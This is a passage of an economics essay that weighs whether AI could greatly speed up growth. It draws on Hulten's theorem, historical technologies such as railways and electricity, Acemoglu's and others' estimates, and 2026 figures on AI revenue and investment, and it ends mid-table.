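As before, Y is real output, A is the industry's productivity and λ is its sales divided by GDP. If buyers need the industry's product and have no good replacement, its share rises after a bad shock and falls after a good one, so the correction makes losses larger and gains smaller. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, shares never change, so Hulten's rule is exact for shocks of any size.

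Baqaee and Farhi's main test is oil. Its price rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and $37 in 1980, as the exporters' cartel OPEC restricted supply and then war and revolution disrupted it further. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. They measure the shock as the shortfall in oil production from its earlier trend, which reached 13% by 1980. Under the original rule, the loss is 1.8% × 13% = 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, the loss is 0.61%.

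A common-sense argument about prices leads to almost the same result. Econbrowser's *Energy theory of value* (2005), defending the small-share argument for oil, points out that drivers who cut back could have kept buying as much petrol by giving up other things. They chose not to, so the lost petrol was worth less to them than it would have cost. That is correct, but the cost they faced was the new, high price. At oil's 1979 share of world output, the missing 13% of oil was worth about 1% of world output, which on this reasoning is the upper limit of the loss. At the 1972 share, it was worth 0.23%, which is the lower limit. Baqaee and Farhi's estimate is halfway between the two. The small-share argument therefore gives only the lowest possible loss when it uses the share from before a shortage.

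The size of the original shock is uncertain. In a 2017 draft, Baqaee and Farhi put the loss at 2.4% of world GDP, compared with 0.7% under the original rule. The correction roughly tripled the loss in both versions, so that ratio is more reliable than either total. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025), a plainer account of the research, adds that a further shock of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

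Even so, a loss of 0.61% is less than three months of normal world growth, far too little to explain the slump of the mid-1970s. The calculation leaves out unemployment and the fall in investment, which probably both made the loss larger. Investment can matter a lot. In Baqaee's later work with Hannes Malmberg on a possible American trade war, US consumption falls by 0.6% if the stock of machines and buildings stays the same and by 2.6% once it has time to shrink.

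Baqaee and Farhi also simulated the American economy, with good and bad shocks of equal size hitting each industry at random. Oil and gas and retail trade had similar shares, but a large bad shock to oil and gas reduced national output by much more. Nearly every industry needs oil, and the economy can't easily raise oil production by sending producers more materials, because they use few from other industries. A large good shock helped less in oil than in retail. Because losses outweighed gains, the shocks reduced average output by about 0.2% when they built up over one year and 1.3% when they built up over four.

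### Shares that shrink and shares that grow

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that activities with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending. A barber cuts hair about as fast as his grandfather did, but he has to earn roughly what a factory worker earns or he will change jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and if people keep buying them, a larger share of spending goes to barbers. The fast-improving industry's share shrinks because its own productivity growth has made its product cheaper.

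Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size, and people use their products in fixed proportions. One industry doubles its productivity every ten years and the other never improves.

| Year | Share of the improving industry | What it adds to annual growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 33% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 11% | 0.8 |

The technology improves as fast in year 30 as at the start, but it adds less than a quarter as much to growth. Output can never more than double, because half the original work never gets easier.

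Real economies are less extreme. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that if every American industry had kept its 1948 share, total factor productivity would have grown by 87% between 1948 and 2014. It actually grew by 68%, so changing shares removed more than a fifth of the growth. Baumol's effect explains only part of this, because people also buy more health care and education when they are richer, and the calculation can't separate the two.

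The Baumol effect means that a small share can overstate what a technology will do. The share of computer chips grew instead, because buyers responded to lower prices by using so many more of them. Economists who study energy saving see a milder version of this when people run a machine more because it is more efficient. Sorrell (2014) explains that this rebound is larger when producers can easily replace other inputs with energy.

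New products also cause a problem, because a product has no sales to weight it by before it exists. Baqaee and three colleagues studied what happens when Belgian manufacturers gain or lose a supplier. For each 1% of suppliers a manufacturer added, its costs per unit fell by about 0.3%. Hulten's theorem assumes perfect competition and smoothly adjustable production. Under those conditions the effect would have been zero, because a supplier that had only just become worth using would save the manufacturer nothing. They report that this turnover of suppliers can plausibly account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018.

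A forecaster who expects a technology to do more than its present share implies has to name the new uses, or show that the input can replace labour and other inputs on a large scale. Which of these might be true of AI, and which tasks would hold it back, are separate questions.

### Railways

Economic historians have tested these ideas on older technologies whose effects are known. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated the "social saving" from railways, which is how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by river, canal and wagon. For farm products it came to less than 3% of national output, so he concluded that American growth had not depended on railways.

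Fogel's estimate of the social saving is the small-share argument with better data. He considered it an upper bound, because without railways people would have shipped less and produced more goods close to their customers. But Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, name Paul David among the economists who thought railways had mattered more than Fogel estimated.

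Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck mapped the railways and waterways, found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and worked out each county's access to markets. Between 1870 and 1890, farmland became about 1.1% more valuable for each 1% improvement in a county's access. In their working paper *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, they estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%. New canals would have made up only 13% of the loss, and better country roads 20%.

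The 64% is a loss in the value of farmland, not in yearly income, so it conflicts with Fogel's estimate less than it seems to. If farmland was worth about two-thirds of a year's national output and earned its owners 8% a year, losing 64% of its value would cost them about 3.4% of output each year, only a little more than Fogel's figure.

The much larger estimate comes from manufacturing. In *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, Hornbeck (2025) estimates that the country would have lost productivity worth 27% of GDP without railways, or 24% if it had built the canals that Fogel thought could replace them. By comparison, railway companies took in roughly 8% of national output in 1890.

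Fogel's estimate of the gains from railways is much smaller than Hornbeck and Rotemberg's because his method assumes that markets are efficient. Suppose the last $100 that a textile mill spends on labour and cotton produces $130 of cloth. The mill ought to expand, but it can't borrow enough, or it keeps output low to hold its prices up. A railway then opens a bigger market, and the mill spends another $1,000 on labour and cotton to serve it. If the return is the same, the extra cloth is worth $300 more than the inputs, and the country gains that $300 on top of what it saves on freight. Fogel's method counts only the freight savings. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) finds that such gaps between the value of output and the cost of inputs account for its much larger estimate, even though the railways did not close them.

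The same reasoning could apply to any widely used technology. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* cites Hornbeck and Rotemberg's view that such distortions are generally larger today than they were in the nineteenth century. But a technology has this extra effect only if it expands businesses that were too small. The 27% estimate also depends on how accurately nineteenth-century census takers recorded manufacturers' costs and revenues, because an unrecorded cost can make it look as if a manufacturer ignored a profitable opportunity.

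Even the high estimate doesn't imply explosive growth. If removing the railways would have cut output by 27%, then they made output 37% higher than it would have been without them. Americans built their network over about sixty years, so on average it added about half a percentage point a year to growth.

### Steam and electricity

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. In "Steam as a General Purpose Technology" (2004), Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to British productivity, and found that it was very small before 1830 and greatest after 1850, almost a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. Early engines burned so much coal that many mill owners preferred water wheels, and only high-pressure engines made steam cheap enough for most uses. At its peak, steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker,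 including the contribution of railways and steamships.

That was a lot for Britain at the time, because output per worker was growing by little more than 1% a year. As with computers, growth accounting does not count better ways of organising work in other industries as part of steam's contribution. Crafts's result is therefore strong evidence that the effect came late, but weaker evidence that it was small.

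Electricity is the best example of a technology whose share of output was a poor guide to its effect. Paul David explained why in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts and belts running to every machine. Owners built multi-storey factories to keep the machines near the engine, and the whole system had to run even if only a few machines were working. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, so they saved some fuel and gained little else.

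The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories then no longer needed the shafts or the heavy, multi-storey buildings that supported them. Owners could lay out machines on one floor in the order the work required, move them when the product changed, and switch off the ones they didn't need. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap a factory that still made money. In 1899, some seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach about half until around 1920.

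Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half of that increase, or 2.5 points a year. If manufacturing generated a quarter of national income, this added about 0.6 points a year to national productivity growth. Electricity sales were then around 2% of GDP, so electricity's cost would have had to fall by about a quarter every year to add as much through savings in its existing uses.

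David's figure is a correlation across industries, and the companies that bought the most motors may also have had the best managers or the newest products. If motors caused only half of what he attributed to them, they still added 0.3 percentage points a year to national growth. An estimate made in 1900 from electricity sales would have missed nearly all of that.

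## Does the small-share argument apply to AI?

People who expect AI to transform the economy think it will do work that people do now, and wages are a far larger part of national income than software or electricity. The small-share argument should therefore use the share of the economy's work that AI can take over. Economists' estimates of that share for the decade after 2024 range from less than 5% of GDP to more than 50%. A calculation that starts from software sales gives AI as little effect as cheaper electricity, because software is about 2% of American GDP.

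### Daron Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known small-share argument about AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. He applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries, so the gain in total factor productivity equals the share of GDP from tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He concluded that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

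Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out his calculation as four numbers and replaced three of them.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's main case | Aghion and Bunel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5% to 68% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 23% to 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27% to 40% |
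| Labour's share of the cost of the tasks | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7% to 12.4% |
| Extra growth (points a year) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07 to 1.24 |

In Acemoglu's version, AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of GDP, but using it would be profitable for only 23% of them, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. Employers would save 27% of their labour costs on those tasks. Since labour is 57% of the total cost, the tasks would become about 15% cheaper. A 15% saving on 4.6% of GDP is worth 0.7% of GDP.

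The 23% is the weakest of these numbers. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Aghion and Bunel point out that it reflects what AI cost at the time, so a ten-year forecast that uses it assumes AI will not become cheaper. In the vision study's projections, the share would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and 80% if they halved every year. Changing only this number from 23% to 50% would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.7% to 1.5%.

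His figure for the saving also looks low. It is the average of a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain by call-centre workers in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel note that the call-centre gain settled at about 25% within a few months, and add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. In all these experiments, AI made suggestions to a person who stayed in charge. Developers have since released agents that can write and test software with much less help, so the early results are a poor guide to the saving in programming today.

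Aghion and Bunel's largest change, raising the share of tasks that AI could affect from 20% to 60%, has less support. It relies on a study of the abilities that jobs require, but a job can require an ability that AI has even if AI can't finish any of the job's tasks. Aghion and Bunel also treat the share of tasks as a share of GDP, which is accurate only if the affected tasks are about as valuable as the others.

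Acemoglu thinks his estimate may be too high because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much of the remaining work depends on context. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he told MIT, though he called the figure disappointing.

Aghion and Bunel use the same theorem as Acemoglu but disagree with him about how much work AI will affect. The elasticity of substitution hardly matters to this dispute. In Aghion and Bunel's main case, tasks worth 30% of GDP become 23% cheaper. For any elasticity from 0 to 1, the formula for larger price changes gives a gain of 7.3% to 8.1%, close to their 6.8%.

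*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post from March, reports that Anthropic applied this framework to data on how people use its chatbot, Claude, and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate. Its customers also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, presumably the ones where it helps most.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu sets aside improvements to work that machines already do, as well as the new tasks that a technology creates. AI might, for example, improve search results without using more computers, or replace expensive quality-control machinery in a factory. Electric motors support this objection, because they mostly replaced steam engines, not workers. But factory owners took about forty years to reorganise around them, so Acemoglu could be nearly right about AI's first ten years even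 if he is wrong about its eventual effect.

Even the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, 1.24 percentage points a year, is less than the 1.5-point increase in the growth rate of American output per hour between 1995 and 2004. They expect this part of AI's effect to be temporary, as the effect of computers was.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expected slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they accept that AI may eventually change most of the economy. They argue that researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. They expect those later steps to take decades.

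Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limits how fast organisations adopt AI where errors can do serious harm. A hospital can't try out a diagnostic system as casually as a student tries a chatbot, because mistakes can kill patients. They also think that test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness. Passing the bar exam shows that a system knows the law, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time specifying and supervising what AI does as it takes over more tasks.

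The argument for slow spread doesn't depend on a small share, because organisations would need time to adopt AI even if it could eventually do all the work that people do. The argument is strongest for AI that needs people to fit it into existing companies. AI that could do the work of managers and engineers might help to redesign a company, or run a new one with no old habits to change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive suddenly, so their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is partly about what AI will be able to do.

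### What if AI could replace workers?

Labour's share of income is 57% in Acemoglu's calculation and 70% in some models of explosive growth. If labour receives 60%, a technology that makes all workers 10% more productive raises total output by about 6%. The same improvement in an industry with 2% of output raises total output by 0.2%. Hulten's theorem therefore supports predicting a large effect from any technology that can do most of what workers do.

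Computers have replaced some workers for decades without having such an effect. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, says this is because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. Companies once employed people called computers to do arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much, but their output is not worth billions of times those people's wages, because the other things a business needs did not increase with it. By contrast, if a country's population doubles, it gets more of every kind of worker, and its output can double too once it has built the extra machines and buildings.

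Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing power only quadruples revenue. He expects that fraction to rise towards a full doubling, or more, as computers become able to do more kinds of work. Economists could check this prediction long before AI replaced most workers, because revenue would have to start rising much faster relative to computing power.

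If AI did more tasks, the level of output would rise, but explosive growth also needs a feedback loop. In Davidson's account, the loop between people and ideas ended when families had fewer children as they grew richer, and AI could restore it. Higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more goods and ideas, raising output again.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express this as a condition:

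β + r > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises if the country has 1% more machines, including AI systems, but the same number of people. The other term, r, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves if research effort rises by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, because ideas become harder to find.

If machines earn 30% of income and people earn the rest, β is about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, and growth does not accelerate. If AI could do everything people do, doubling the machines would double output, so β would be 1 and the sum 1.32. A given percentage rise in output would then pay for enough machines and research to raise output by a larger percentage. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, the sum would pass 1 once AI had taken over a little more than half of labour's share. Explosive growth looks fairly easy to reach here because the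 Cobb–Douglas model assumes that more machines can always make up for a shortage of human work.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. The condition is:

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Based on the price of chips and an estimate of how much computing a brain does, building an AI system that does one person's work would cost about $15,000. At that cost, a country would need to save 20% of its income, which is an ordinary rate.

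This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. At $150,000, the country would have to save all its income, and at $1,500, only 4%. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much more than a factor of ten, and software may use computing power less efficiently than a brain. The $15,000 figure also excludes robots, which AI would need for cooking, building and nursing. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence and give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100. They report that Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

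Shulman describes a much larger economy. He calculates that 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could supply about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 computers as efficient as a human brain. If each earned $100 an hour, day and night, their work would be worth about $50 billion a year for each person. But $100 an hour is the price of skilled work today, while it is scarce. Shulman's own example of the human computers shows why the price would fall if there were so much more skilled work available.

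### Weak links

How much AI can raise output depends on the tasks it cannot do. Suppose an office has ten workers, five who draft contracts and five who check them. If software drafts the contracts at no cost, all ten workers can check, and the office completes twice as many contracts. It can't complete more than that, because a person still has to check each one.

This is an elasticity of substitution of 0. With an elasticity of 0.5, the office can partly make up for less checking by having the software do more, and output can rise as much as fourfold. If tasks with a share a of all costs become free and σ is the elasticity, output can rise at most by a factor of:

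(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | Maximum output, elasticity 0 (start = 1) | Maximum output, elasticity 0.5 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Growth of 30% a year for twenty years would multiply output by 190. This would require tasks that make up 99.5% of all costs to become free if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0, or 93% if it is 0.5. The limit on output disappears only as that share approaches 100%.

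Bottlenecks of this kind would still allow a very large boom. If AI made half of all work free over twenty years, it would add 3.5 percentage points a year to growth at an elasticity of 0, and about 7 points at 0.5. Even the lower figure would more than double the normal American growth rate. Anyone who expects little from AI because of bottlenecks therefore also has to argue that it will affect much less than half of all work or spread slowly.

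Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for these weak links, the tasks that hold output back, in seventy years of American data. A company normally replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people. They found that machines' productivity at the tasks they perform grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less from 1950 to 2023.

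Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both simulations, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

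These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quoted an earlier abstract, which put output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. The paper's March version omits those figures.

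Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that AI will probably be "the most transformative technology of the modern era" eventually. The disagreement is about how soon it will speed up growth. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones's work. The post itself predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that companies will automate the remaining tasks much sooner than Jones assumes.

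Under the formula, the share of work that only people can do would have to shrink by 23% a year at an elasticity of 0, or by 12% at 0.5, for output to grow by 30% a year after the economy reaches its limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a new model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two models are compatible because weak links limit output at any given moment, while rapid automation keeps raising that limit.

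Customers may also want a person to do some jobs even if a machine could do them. Nannies are a common example, but Shulman thinks parents would choose a robot nanny, especially if hiring a person for an hour cost about what they earn in an hour. The robot could be available day and night, know more than the best teacher and never lose its temper. He is probably right about many services that people buy for the result, but people still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have played better for decades. If services that people want from a person kept a fixed 10% of spending, they would not stop growth elsewhere, but their slow improvement would have a 10% weight in total growth. If people needed them in fixed proportion to everything else, these services would eventually limit all growth.

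### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Few people work in AI research, so making them more productive would add almost nothing directly to GDP. But it could lead to better AI, which could do more of the other work in the economy. Whether AI can remove weak links quickly depends partly on how much it speeds up this research.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient training methods, which produce better AI. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. The loop sustains itself only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

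They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They calculated that a one-point rise in the score would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. If it stayed at 9%, AI would still eventually progress about two and a half times as fast as it would with the same growth in researchers and computers but no feedback from AI to research.

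The 9% is a rough estimate, partly because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same limit for AI research that applies to the economy. If people still have to do half the work, even unlimited computing power can at most double research capacity at an elasticity of 0, or quadruple it at 0.5. Researchers also need computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. AI that suggests a hundred times as many experiments is of limited use if the company can run only twice as many.

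AI research might also speed up without making the rest of the economy grow faster. Computers can easily check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of work millions of times. It is harder for them to check whether a manager handled a dispute well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that affect the economy. Their 15% threshold concerns only AI's own progress, so GDP growth might not rise even if AI crosses it.

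Other sciences have similar limits. Aghion and Bunel mention GNoME, an AI system that has suggested many new materials, but laboratories still have to make and test them. If AI does make researchers more productive year after year, Aghion and Bunel expect a permanent increase in growth. Their estimate of 0.68 points leaves out this increase, and they don't quantify it.

### Does a century and a half of steady growth count against AI?

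Electricity, engines and computers spread through the whole American economy, and income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Many economists doubt that AI will speed up growth when none of these did. In the largest survey of long-run growth that Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. But the survey showed them data only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

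The usual reply is that growth has risen tenfold before. A simple curve fits Davidson's figures for world output back to 10,000 BC, but if it continued, output would become infinite in 2047. So the curve can't hold for long, although it shows that a forecaster in 1700 who assumed constant growth would have been badly wrong.

Economists' explanation of the steady 2% growth gives a better reason to doubt that it must continue. In the models Davidson favours, ideas become harder to find, and growth has stayed constant only because the number of researchers has kept rising. As population growth slows, the number of researchers should rise more slowly, and so should income. AI systems that could do research would make up for the shortfall in researchers, and perhaps far exceed it. Davidson concludes that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible this century.

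The record of steady growth is still strong evidence about technologies that replace only some workers. In 1870 about half of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2% are. Machines took over most of the work in the country's largest industry, and growth did not accelerate. Workers moved to jobs that machines could not do, and those jobs became a larger part of the economy. AI that leaves people plenty of such jobs will probably have a similar effect. The record is much weaker evidence about AI that could also do the jobs workers would move to.

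For forecasts of the next ten or twenty years, the record since 1870 deserves more weight than estimates of output in ancient times, because the data are better and the economy they describe is more like ours. Davidson agrees, and gives the longer history more weight only for forecasts further ahead.

### Could regulation stop AI as it slowed reactors?

Safety rules made American reactors more expensive, though poor management and complicated designs also raised costs. Governments could slow AI too, by limiting research, blocking data centres or banning companies from using it for certain jobs.

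Shulman accepts that rich countries often prevent people from building homes, factories and power plants. But he points to China and Dubai, where builders have put up cities very quickly, and argues that governments allow more construction when it pays better. He also argues that countries that refused to allow it would fall behind their rivals economically and militarily. Erdil and Besiroglu add that stopping AI would require most of the world to cooperate for a long time, while the cost of training AI systems kept falling.

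The history of nuclear power is weak evidence against this. France and South Korea built reactors while the United States hesitated, but the countries that held back lost little. Even halving the cost of electricity would have added only about 1% to 3% to American output. A country that gave up growth of 10% a year would lose more than that every few months, so its government would be under much greater pressure to change its mind.

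Shulman's reply is weaker where he assumes that large gains overcome local opposition. By his own account, legal limits on building have pushed house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. The limits have survived for decades, even though builders could make enormous profits if they were allowed to build more. The people who would gain from new housing often live elsewhere, while the neighbours who object can vote. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI could similarly vote for limits on it.

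AI may also be easier to control than the falling cost of training suggests. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Governments could find and regulate these companies and data centres more easily than they could stop people from copying a finished program. Military rivalry would make an agreement difficult, but shared fear of the technology could give rivals a reason to seek one.

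Governments could prevent explosive growth without banning AI. Suppose laws required a person to approve every prescription, contract and building plan, and such tasks made up 30% of all costs. Even if everything else became free, output could rise only 3.3-fold at an elasticity of 0, or 11-fold at 0.5. Many professions already have licensing rules that could have this effect. Such laws would still allow decades of fast growth, so they are a much better argument against growth of 30% a year than against growth of 5%.

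Accidents could make regulation stricter. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage a whole system. AI that is much better than people at programming could help a criminal attack banks long before AI could run a hospital. Voters might then see serious harm from AI before they saw much growth.

### What can three hyped technologies show?

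Nuclear power, fusion and the internet are a poor sample for estimating how often high expectations for a technology come true. They are famous partly because of the promises people made about them, and promises that fail badly are easy to remember. Nuclear power and fusion are also similar cases, since people expected both to supply electricity. Even if half of all hyped technologies greatly accelerated growth, three chosen at random would all fail to do so one time in eight.

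Choosing successful technologies creates the opposite problem. Aghion and Bunel made a second forecast by comparing AI with two earlier waves of technology. As European factories electrified, productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–32, then fell to 1.4% in 1933–38.

 

Their other comparison is with information technology in the United States, where growth rose by 0.8 percentage points, from 1.4% to 2.2%. In both comparisons, they attribute the entire speed-up to the technology. Byrne and colleagues could trace only about half of the American speed-up after 1995 directly to IT, and applying that fraction would cut the 0.8 points to about 0.4. A forecaster who compared AI with nuclear power instead would expect AI to add almost nothing to growth.

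Americans have adopted hundreds of important technologies since 1870, and none has produced a lasting acceleration in growth. That is much stronger evidence than the disappointments of nuclear power, fusion and the internet, and it makes an acceleration from any ordinary new technology unlikely. But neither group includes a technology that could do most of the work that people do.

The three cases are more useful for testing particular arguments. Nuclear power shows that engineers can badly underestimate the cost of a technology that already works. The internet became cheap and popular without raising growth by more than a few tenths of a percentage point. Neither technology replaced workers across the economy, so neither tests the claim that AI would.

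A fairer sample would start from a measure available at the time, such as patents or investment, and follow every technology it covered. It would include many little-known failures, as well as inventions such as the small electric motor, which raised productivity a great deal although few people had promised that it would change the world.

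## Is AI yet large enough to show in national output?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by late 2026 economists had almost four years of data on the kind of AI that companies now sell. Spending on data centres, chips and software for AI shows up clearly in the national accounts, but AI's effect on how much people produce is much harder to find.

### AI revenue and investment as shares of GDP

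US GDP was about $33 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of AI models, together took in about $27 billion in that quarter, or 0.33% of that quarter's GDP. In 2025 their share was under 0.06%.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Anthropic's come from documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue. Auditors have to check the annual figures in such a filing, but usually not the quarterly ones. OpenAI has filed nothing publicly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. According to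 capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 revenue figure comes from a leaked audited statement that the Financial Times verified.

Unofficial figures can be badly wrong. In the autumn of 2026, investors believed that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $70 billion, but the correct rate was about $50 billion. They had started from an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later reported. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), they had calculated the August estimate by Anthropic's method, which OpenAI doesn't use.

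AI investment is much larger than AI revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the magazine Barron's added up spending on computers, communications equipment, data-centre buildings, software, and research and development. The total was about 8% of real GDP in 2025, 余 reported in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*. This measure of AI is far too broad, because it includes drug companies' research and banks' payroll software.

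| | Amount at an annual rate | Share of US GDP | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.01% | company filing, audited |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.04% | audited statement, leaked |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.21% | company filing, probably unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 0.12% | unnamed person |
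| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | over $700 billion | about 2% | company plans |

Revenue and investment overlap, so we can't add them together. Anthropic's spending on computing rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $19 billion, more than half its revenue. Much of this spending pays for data centres that other companies built.

The revenue share of 0.33% is inflated by sales to foreign customers, and the same revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. But the figure also leaves out AI sold by Google, Microsoft and smaller companies, which makes it too low. In the simplest version of the small-share argument, making both companies' services free would leave Americans at most about 0.3% richer.

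### How AI investment raises GDP before productivity

GDP includes a data centre when it is built, whether or not anyone does useful work with it. A boom in data-centre spending can therefore raise growth years before AI makes workers more productive, or even if AI never does.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $60 million goes on servers from Taiwan and $40 million on American builders and software. Statisticians record $100 million of investment and subtract $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. They subtract the imports because the investment figure includes goods made outside the United States, not because the imports did any harm.

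Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending goes from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3% of GDP, the extra growth disappears. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts that AI spending will slow in 2027.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a repost from a market blog, attributes 2.8 percentage points of growth to consumer spending, 2.1 to fixed investment, 1.6 to inventories and 1.0 to government, with trade subtracting 3.2. Estimates of AI's part in growth differ widely, mainly because they treat imports differently.

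| Who made the estimate | Period | Points of annual growth | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
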